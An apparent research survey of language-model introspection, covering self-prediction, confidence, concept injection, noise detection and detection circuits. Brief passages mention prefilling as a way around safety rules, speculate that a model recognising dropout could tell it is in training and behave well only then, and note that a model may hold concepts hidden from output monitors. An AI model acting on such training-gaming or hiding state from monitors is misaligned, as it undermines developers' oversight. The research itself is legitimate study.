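Suppose A predicts its own behaviour correctly on 600 of 1,000 new prompts, and B predicts A's behaviour correctly on 450. The self-advantage is 60% − 45%, or 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck. With only 100 prompts, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same difference would be much less convincing.

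A might also be better than B at this sort of question. To check, researchers can swap the roles and have both models predict B. If B scores 58% about itself and A scores 44% about B, each model predicts itself better than the other model does, which a difference in general ability can't explain. The training record can't explain it either, because both models learned from the same one. But the test still compares A with only one outsider, and a different outsider might have done better.

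### The original result

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models in *Looking Inward*. Most questions were about simple properties of short replies, such as what a particular letter would be or whether the model would favour a short-term or a long-term option. After training on a record of its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted that behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same record, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it.

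They then tested whether a model's predictions would change when its behaviour did. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour so that it responded differently to prompts, without further training in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour about 35% of the time and its old behaviour about 22% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing its old behaviour. So the predictions were at least partly grounded, though 35% is low if people are to rely on them.

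The models needed fine-tuning to do well even on these simple questions. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing, and the skill did not carry over to kinds of question very different from the training examples.

### Simulating an answer

A model could pass this test without observing anything about itself. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has to say what the second letter of its reply would be. Its earlier layers could work out "Canberra", as they would when answering directly, and later layers could then pick out the "a". Binder and colleagues suggest this kind of self-simulation as a possible mechanism.

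A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, argued that the fine-tuned models had merely learned to rephrase the question. On this view, a model asked about the third letter of its hypothetical response treats this as asking for the third letter of the answer. One of the researchers replied that if models are consistently right in cases where they behave differently from each other, this still suggests minimal introspection.

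Both can be right because they use different definitions. If model B uses the same method to predict model A's answer, it gets the second letter of its own answer, which is wrong whenever the two models would reply differently. Model A therefore has privileged access, though not introspection in Singh and colleagues' strict sense.

Simulation also explains the other findings in *Looking Inward*. Fine-tuning that changes a model's answers will change its simulated answers too, so its predictions should follow its behaviour. A network can perhaps compute a one-word reply internally before it writes anything, but not a whole story.

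An experiment by Naphade and colleagues fits the same explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer 500 ordinary questions with arbitrary labels as the first or second word. They then asked it questions like "What will my first word likely be?", which were not in the fine-tuning data. The model learned to give the right labels anyway. It seems to have treated a question about its reply to a prompt much like the prompt itself.

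Self-simulation could still be useful to a developer, but only for behaviour that the question can trigger. If a model would behave badly only when it believed nobody was watching, a simulation prompted by a developer's question might leave out that belief and predict good behaviour.

### Outsiders that closely resemble the model

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and were trained on different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this makes GPT-4o a poor outside observer of Llama. If Llama predicts its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does, the reason may be that GPT-4o is too different from Llama to learn its behaviour easily. Song and colleagues therefore ask whether a model predicts itself better than a nearly identical model would.

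They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on grammar and word prediction. These subjects allow two separate measurements. Take the sentences "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A direct measurement compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences as strings of text:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The other measurement, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies. If the model uses its own knowledge of language to reply, its ΔMeta should correlate more closely with its own ΔDirect than with that of another model, even a very similar one. The most similar models in the study were versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random seeds.

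The models were good at grammar by both measures, so they understood the questions. But across the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The correlation was somewhat higher between similar models than between dissimilar ones, and when a model was paired with itself, the correlation was no higher than that similarity effect would predict. Word prediction gave the same result, including on sequences of random words, where there was no correct answer that could make the models agree.

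This is good evidence that the models did not consult their own probabilities when answering these questions. It doesn't overturn *Looking Inward*, because nobody trained these models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues found that training was needed. But the advantage reported in *Looking Inward* could have another explanation, because that study did not control for how similar the models were.

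### Models that learn to describe their own features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that training produced a clear self-advantage. Their main task was to describe features, which are directions in a network's activations that respond to a recognisable kind of input, such as the names of cities. They used an automated method to describe each feature in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained several models to produce the description when given the feature as a list of numbers, and tested the models on unseen features.

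Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70. In a test that used whole activations instead of single features, Llama scored 50 and Qwen 21. Llama also needed far fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score on the first measure, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

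Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, but the scores of closely related models suggest that being able to read the activations matters more than being the model they came from. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77 on Llama-3.1-8B's features, no worse than Llama-3.1-8B's own score. Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger but has differently organised activations, scored only 64. Its score rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's. The task also only requires a model to interpret activations that a researcher supplies, which is different from noticing what is going on inside it during a conversation.

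This objection is weaker against another of their experiments, in which the models received only text. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Qwen's predictions about itself were completely right 83% of the time, up from 9% before training, while Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen were completely right 58% of the time. Qwen could again have simulated itself, by working out its answer as though the hint were not there.

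### Why some tasks show an advantage and others do not

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same pair of models on a much wider range of behaviour and found no advantage in self-prediction. They took prompts from real conversations and asked whether a particular edit, such as renaming a variable in some code, would change something the model had done. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, separately trained both on examples about Llama, and tested each pair on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims. In both cases, the model trained on the other model's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that had only read the conversation.

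Karvonen and colleagues say they are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when they tested GPT-4o and Llama 70B on predictions about hints. Or predicting a wider range of behaviour may require more training. A model may first have to learn what the target generally does, which an outsider can also learn, before it can benefit from information the outsider lacks. It would reach that second stage sooner on a narrow task.

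A model's advantage over an outside observer may also depend on the kind of answer it has to predict. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model had to predict one letter, which it could compute internally in a single step. The behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied mostly appeared in long replies, and an edit counted as changing a behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent over many samples. A network can't simulate dozens of long replies before it answers yes or no. It has to rely on a general sense of what affects its behaviour, which an outsider with the same training can also learn. This would also explain why the advantage in *Looking Inward* was limited to simple tasks.

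Naphade and colleagues sort tests by how much the model has to predict. Short-term policy introspection concerns the next few words, and long-term policy introspection concerns something that emerges only over a long response. Inverse policy introspection means working backwards from an output to the input that produced it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of a reply not yet written
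- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning at length
- deciding which of five similarly worded questions led to a given reply
- writing clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the model then has to guess.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.02). But the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour. A model can outperform an untrained observer much more easily than one trained on thousands of examples of its behaviour, so this result can't show privileged access by the standard of the cross-trained test.

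The ethical dilemmas allow a different comparison, between a model's prediction and its own first impulse. Naphade and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 chose each side after reasoning, how often it predicted it would, and how often it chose each side when answering immediately. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. The model may have had some information about where its reasoning would lead. Asking it to predict its considered choice may also have made it think about the dilemma more carefully, and Naphade and colleagues conjecture that such a request leads to a broader analysis.

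The results suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside model can when the behaviour is short enough to simulate, the model has been trained to report it, and the outside model would have behaved differently. Where models mostly agree, as they do about grammar, the outside model can often predict the other's behaviour from what it would do itself.

### Confidence

The oldest question in this field, and the one with the most obvious practical use, is whether a model can predict when it is likely to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question,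 whether they would get it right.

Calibration doesn't require privileged access. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. The two models did about equally well on each set of answers. Using a more capable model as the predictor helped more than using the model that had given the answer.

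This is less surprising given that whether an answer is correct depends partly on facts about the world. An outsider who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra can check a model's answer without knowing anything about the model. Some errors may also be undetectable from a model's internal states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that when a model states a falsehood because it retrieved the wrong information, its internal states look the same as they do for correct answers.

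Recent studies test instead whether models act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they advised caution and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer.

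GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was much more likely to abstain when its original confidence had been low, and it became more likely to answer than to abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Its confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did, as measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different positions. The model was therefore responding to more than whether a question was usually hard for it. But it did not use this information very well. Declining more than half of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 64% to 69%.

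To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model whose activations they could change. They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones. Adding the vector at its greatest strength reduced abstention to 7%, while subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. However, they defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of the option to abstain, so the vector may contain a preference for answering over abstaining. That preference would change the model's choices whether or not the vector also changed an estimate of being right.

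In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a game in which a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team aims to get as many right answers as possible, so the model should delegate the questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, and he controlled for surface signs of difficulty such as topic and length.

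Many of the models delegated more often on questions they had previously answered wrong, but the partial correlations never exceeded 0.3 (1 would be perfect). The correlations reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the choices with how uncertain the model had been rather than whether it had been right. Estimates of how many educated people would know the answer, together with other outward signs of difficulty, often predicted delegation just as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the pair to beat its better member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

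Delegation requires a model to judge whether it knows an answer, but not to predict what that answer would be. Ackerman tested this kind of prediction with another game. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the original. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a control version, the model is told only that its earlier answer was lost in transmission. This version measures how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

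Several models with no special training in self-prediction changed their answers more often when they were told they had been wrong. Ackerman checked whether they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or just becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed behaviour on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these explanations could account for. Even the most successful models made only about half of the changes they should have made.

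## Can a model notice changes made to its internal activity?

When a model declines to answer a question it would have got wrong, researchers have to infer which internal states, if any, it used. Concept injection removes much of this guesswork because the researcher creates an internal state and checks whether the model reports it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first published experiments with this method in 2025. Some of the company's Claude models could occasionally notice an injected concept and name it, even though the text contained no clues to it.

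### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins. The same prompt with many other words in place of "bread" gives an average set of activations. Subtracting this average removes whatever all such prompts have in common, and the remainder should mostly concern bread:

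steering vector = (activations for "bread") − (average activations for other words).

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations for "bread" are (4, 1, 7) and the average is (3, 1, 2), the steering vector is (1, 0, 5). Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly selected words this way. For some other concepts, Lindsey compared two prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for text in capital letters.

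The researcher then adds the vector at the same layer while the model is processing an unrelated conversation:

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector.

With a strength of 2, an old activation of (2, 3, 1) becomes (4, 3, 11). The words of the conversation stay the same.

In that conversation, the researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. After a fixed reply of "Ok", the researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. Control trials use the same text with no injection.

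Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases in which injection makes the model write the word and the model notices it only after reading its own output.

One successful trial used the vector for "constellations". Claude Opus 4.1 began, "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" It then named constellations and described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. Researchers can check the claim of detection and the named concept against what Lindsey injected, but not the reported vividness, which may be a confabulation.

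In a failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model answered: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection clearly affected the answer, but the model denied noticing it. In another failed trial, with "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, started to compare its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", broke off and then said that it did detect a thought. This doesn't count as noticing the injection, because by then the model could have worked out the answer from its own words.

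### What the Claude models detected

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey found these settings by trying many, which tends to inflate the result slightly. None of the publicly available Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. A model with a false-positive rate of up to about 3% could produce that result by luck, but even that rate is far below the 20% success rate.

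Injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. Injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought might be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to detect a thought, but it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

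Opus 4.1 could also notice vectors that had no clear meaning. It noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for concepts. At strength 4, it noticed reversed concept vectors about as often as the originals. The words that the model claimed to notice in these trials, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, although it may have detected that something was there.

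Success also depended on the concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and it missed some concepts at strengths that worked for others. Weak injections often had no visible effect, and very strong ones caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "vegetables", for example, the model lost its sense of identity and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

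The model did much worse when the experiment wasn't explained to it. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", since the model had never encountered anything like them in training. That is a fair reason to expect better results under more natural conditions, but nobody knows whether natural states, which are less abrupt than an injection, would be easier or harder to notice.

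Post-training made a large difference. Base models had fairly high false-positive rates, and none did better than chance overall. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these often claimed to detect thoughts in control trials. Apart from Opus 4 and 4.1, a model's general capability was a poor predictor of how well it did.

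Comparing a cautious model with one that says yes readily requires a measure that takes false positives into account. Psychologists have long used one called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0. A model that detects 60% of injections but also claims to detect one in 40% of control trials has a d′ of about 0.5. A model that detects 20%, with 1% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.5, so it is better at telling the two kinds of trial apart even though it detects fewer injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which adapts Lindsey's procedure to open models, borrows its control trials from this tradition. But d′ can't correct for injections that make the model say yes to everything, because that happens only on injected trials. Researchers still need unrelated questions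 to rule it out.

### Three related experiments

If injection made a model hallucinate that it had read the word "bread", reporting that word would be a mistake about the input rather than introspection. To test for this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. A grader matched the reported word to a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to be exact. All the Claude models did both far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

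Lindsey did not find this very surprising, since earlier research had shown that middle and later layers carry more abstract information than the words. The experiment is also weaker evidence of introspection than the main one, because an urge to say the word ("love" in Lindsey's example) would be enough to produce the result.

The next experiment used prefilling, in which a user or developer writes part of a model's reply, sometimes to get around its safety rules. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

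Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the forced reply, did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the reply. It seems to have compared the word with something it had computed earlier, perhaps a plan for what to say.

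The activations may not have contained a plan, though. The injection could have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and then "bread" would have looked like a sensible reply even to a model with no memory of what it had intended. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, which shows that it could read the words but doesn't show how it interpreted them. As Lindsey acknowledges, the model could have used anything from the raw text to a nearly finished intention. The most effective layer was slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than in the main experiment, which suggests a different mechanism was involved.

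The last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey asked them to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the activations at each word of the sentence and the steering vector for "aquariums". Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

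Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Most also represented it somewhat more than usual when told not to, rather like people told not to think of a polar bear. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Statements that only mentioned aquariums, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums", had much less effect.

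In Opus 4.1, the extra activity faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had almost no influence on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it lasted through the final layer. Opus 4.1 could apparently keep a concept active without any sign of it in the text, which matters to anyone trying to monitor a model by reading its output. But Lindsey points out that models may not need introspection for this. An instruction to think about aquariums could draw the network's attention to the word without the model keeping track of its own state.

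### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected and identified the concept, which leaves open whether one mechanism does both. Lederman and Mahowald separated detection from identification in their study of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected each of 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 and 771 other common nouns) at many layers and strengths, in 61,575 trials with Qwen and 26,272 with Llama.

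At the most favourable layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only replies that were coherent or that denied having thoughts at all. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They identified the injected concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. These identification rates are more comparable to Claude's 20% than the detection rates are, since Lindsey also required the model to name the right concept. They may be too high, because the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, had instructions to be extremely lenient about what counted as correct.

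Some of Qwen's detections may reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where detection was most convincing, injected versions of Qwen also said 29% of the time that they felt as though they had hands. They answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the detection rate at that setting. At many other layers, the effect is hard to separate from a willingness to agree, as the answers about a different model's injection showed.

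When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or 74.8%. It also gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word. "Apple" was Llama's most common wrong answer too, at 21.3%. A model with partial information about the concept should make related mistakes, such as guessing "milk" when the concept is bread, but the wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concepts. Even excluding "apple", they tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as though the models were defaulting to typical nouns.

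Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is largely content-agnostic, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On this account, it names the right concept mainly because steering makes it more likely to talk about that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice a real change in themselves and then make up a plausible explanation. Lindsey had similarly suggested that the surprising part is that the model notices the injection at all, since steered models naturally go on to mention the concept.

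If detection and identification are separate processes, it should be possible to affect one much more than the other. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by replacing the model's fixed reply of "Ok" with the name of the injected concept. This improved identification more than detection at every layer in both models. For Qwen, the largest gain in identification was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and the largest in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. In control trials, the models never reported an injection, even though the concept's name was in the text.

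This shows that models can use the text to work out which concept was injected. They may also have other information about the injection, since a concept already on the page would be easier to name even if they did.

Stopping the injection just before the reply is a better test. This hardly changed Qwen's detection rate at most layers, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Many of the earlier right answers for those layers seem to have come from steering during the reply.

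The timing of the guesses also suggests that Qwen detects an injection before it identifies the concept. Qwen produced "apple" and other wrong guesses about 12 words into its reply. Correct guesses came later, after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Yet a grader that read the replies one word at a time could often tell from the first token whether Qwen would claim to detect something. If Qwen had already identified the concept at that point, it would have had no reason to wait before naming it.

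The evidence is less clear for injections at layers 20 to 40. Stopping these early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the right concept, so steering during the reply can't explain those answers. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering during the prompt leaves effects that take time to overcome the model's default guess, but a slow form of recognition would produce much the same results. They also cite evidence that information about the concept remains in the network after steering stops, but point out that the part of the network that detects injections may be unable to use it.

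Opus 4.1's greater success with some concepts is consistent with content-blind detection, because the model could be more sensitive to some directions in its activations than to others without being able to tell them apart.

### Changes that have no meaning

Steering a model towards a concept always makes it more likely to mention that concept, whether or not it recognises the change. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, avoided this problem by using changes that don't point towards any concept. They tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters.

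Dropout sets each number in a list of activations to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. With p = 0.5, for example, (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 8, 0). Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every number, usually small and equally likely to be positive or negative. The researchers applied one of these while a model read a particular sentence, then asked a question with two possible answers. They recorded only the model's most probable next token, so its answer could not depend on text it had already generated.

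The easiest task was to say which of two sentences Fornasiere and colleagues had disturbed. All eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. To check that the models weren't just drawn to the disturbed sentence, the researchers also asked simple questions such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would have got half of these wrong. Accuracy on these questions stayed above 95% within a range of strengths they identified for each model. For most models, they also ruled out that disturbed sentences merely seemed less probable as text.

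They then showed the models a single sentence and asked whether a disturbance had been applied. When there was none, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. When the disturbance was strongest, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The disturbance did not make them say yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French. The detection rates are much higher than those for concept injection, but the researchers disturbed every layer and told the model which sentence to consider.

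Fornasiere and colleagues found that Olmo3.1-32B could easily tell which of two sentences they had disturbed, yet it rarely said that a single sentence had been disturbed. They tested versions saved during training and found that preference optimisation had made the model more likely to say no to any question without a clear answer. A model's denial may therefore reflect its answering habits more than what it can detect. The base version of Olmo was already better than chance at choosing between two sentences, although it could not answer the yes-or-no question. Pretraining seems to have produced some sensitivity to disturbance, and later training affected whether the model reported it.

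Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both dropout and noise as the disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards answering "dropout". Even with the strongest noise, it correctly answered "noise" only 14.5% of the time. But when the researchers offered the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of the 50 other pairs of labels they tried, including "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

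Most of the other models improved when the prompt included labelled examples, and three of the eight averaged more than 75% accuracy. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels for the two disturbances, which should not have mattered if the labels were only arbitrary names. These models seem to have already had some association between the words and the disturbances' effects on their activations, even though, according to their technical documentation, neither disturbance was part of their training.

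The Qwen models are a partial exception to content-blind detection because they could detect something about the kind of change, not only that a change had happened. A simple program could distinguish dropout from noise using the activations, so it isn't surprising that the information is there. But Fornasiere and colleagues can't explain how a model connects that information to the right word.

They are also concerned that a model could use this ability to tell when it is being trained. Some developers use dropout only during training, so a model that recognised dropout could do this even if the prompt contained no hint. Such a model would have a reason to give the answers its developers wanted during training, so that its weights would not be changed, and then to behave differently later. None of the experiments tested whether a model would do this, and many recent models are trained without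 dropout.

### Models released since Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic has released several more capable models since Lindsey's experiments, but its main safety documents do not list a test that would update the 20% figure. The contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include several studies of the models' internal activity but no concept-injection test.

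Both documents describe what the models say about their own self-reports. In interviews, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its statements against evidence of its internal states. Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern was that it might be giving positive answers only because it was trained to. Both points are good guidance for researchers, but they are self-reports too, and training may have produced them in the same way.

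*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could detect words falsely attributed to them, by asking each to estimate the probability that someone had tampered with part of a conversation. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen altered passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, followed by Opus 4.5 at 0.75. Several older models, including GPT-4o, scored below 0.5. Opus 4.6 had a d′, another measure of how well it distinguished altered passages from genuine ones, of 1.20.

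These scores can't be compared directly with Lindsey's, because the study altered the text, not the activations. A model might spot the changes from a difference in style, as an outside reader could. It made little difference which other model had written the inserted text, which suggests that the better models were detecting a general mismatch with their own style.

Small open models can also do some of these tasks. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) covers six Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models and reports that all those with more than a billion parameters scored above chance. When the task was to compare the strengths of injections, accuracy rose from about 85% for the smallest Gemma model to 95% for the largest. But a model can judge how strong an injection is without knowing what it is about, so these high scores don't show that the models could identify what was injected. *Open-Weight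 Masked Introspection* also reports that models detect injections far more reliably than they identify them.

Training can raise detection and identification rates well above Lindsey's. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and identify them with 84%. So a network can learn to report the content of an injection, though models rarely do so without such training. However, training on detection alone did little to improve identification, and neither kind of training much improved the model's control over the concepts it represented.

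## What happens inside the network when a model reports on itself?

Detection rates show that an injection can change a model's answer, but not how the altered activations produce different words. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced much of this process in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They followed Lindsey's procedure with 500 concepts, usually injecting at layer 37.

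### Switching off the answer "no"

Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activations at each position separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. At layer 45 this reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop at any layer. When they copied that MLP's output from an injected run into an ordinary one, the model started to report injections that had not happened.

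To see what the MLPs were computing, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break an MLP's computation into many "features", each responding to a particular kind of input. They picked out the 200 features that pushed the answer hardest towards "No" and called them gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector points in its original direction or the opposite one.

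These gates produce a default answer of "no", and the model can report an injection only if something switches them off. When the researchers set the gates in injected runs back to their normal level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates in ordinary runs the values they have during an injection, the model claimed to detect something up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect in either test, so the model apparently says yes because the default "no" has been suppressed.

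The features that switch off the gates, which the researchers call evidence carriers, are mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows in its preferred direction. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others are general, including several for interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them has much effect by itself. But when the researchers removed the whole set's response to an injection, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled, even when the injected concept was "monuments", which the model never detected. Injections of such concepts also reach the gates, but tend not to suppress them enough for the model to detect the injection.

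Macar and colleagues tested whether the model detects some steering vectors merely because they point in a direction that makes it say yes to anything. They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it usually missed, and found the direction that best represented the average difference between the groups. They then took the vector for each concept in the first group and changed its component along this direction to match that of a concept in the second group. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but it should have collapsed if the direction explained everything. Keeping that component and swapping the rest of the vector reduced detection to 44.4%, so both parts of the vector affect detection.

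The second test took pairs of concepts and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's in both orders, giving two exactly opposite directions. If a single "yes" direction were responsible for detection, at most one of the two could trigger it. But both did in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts the model usually missed. The circuit can explain this, because different carriers can respond to opposite changes and still switch off the same gates.

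Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. To study naming separately, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, which claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model fill in the concept. Models named the concept best when it was injected in a late layer, but detected the injection best when it was in the middle layers. Setting the gates back to normal cut detection by about three quarters but reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, based on behaviour alone, that detection and naming are largely separate.

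### Why preference optimisation matters

The base version of Gemma3-27B answered yes in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. The gates' characteristic response to injections was also much weaker in the base model. Post-training must therefore have built or greatly strengthened the circuit.

To find out which stage was responsible, Macar and colleagues tested the versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that its developers had saved during training. The base model often reported injections that had not happened. So did the next version, which had learned to imitate example replies through supervised fine-tuning. The version trained with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was the first to detect some real injections with almost no false positives.

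The researchers then did their own short training runs, mostly starting from the fine-tuned version and using 5,000 pairs of replies. They subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate, so a score of zero means the model could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
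| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
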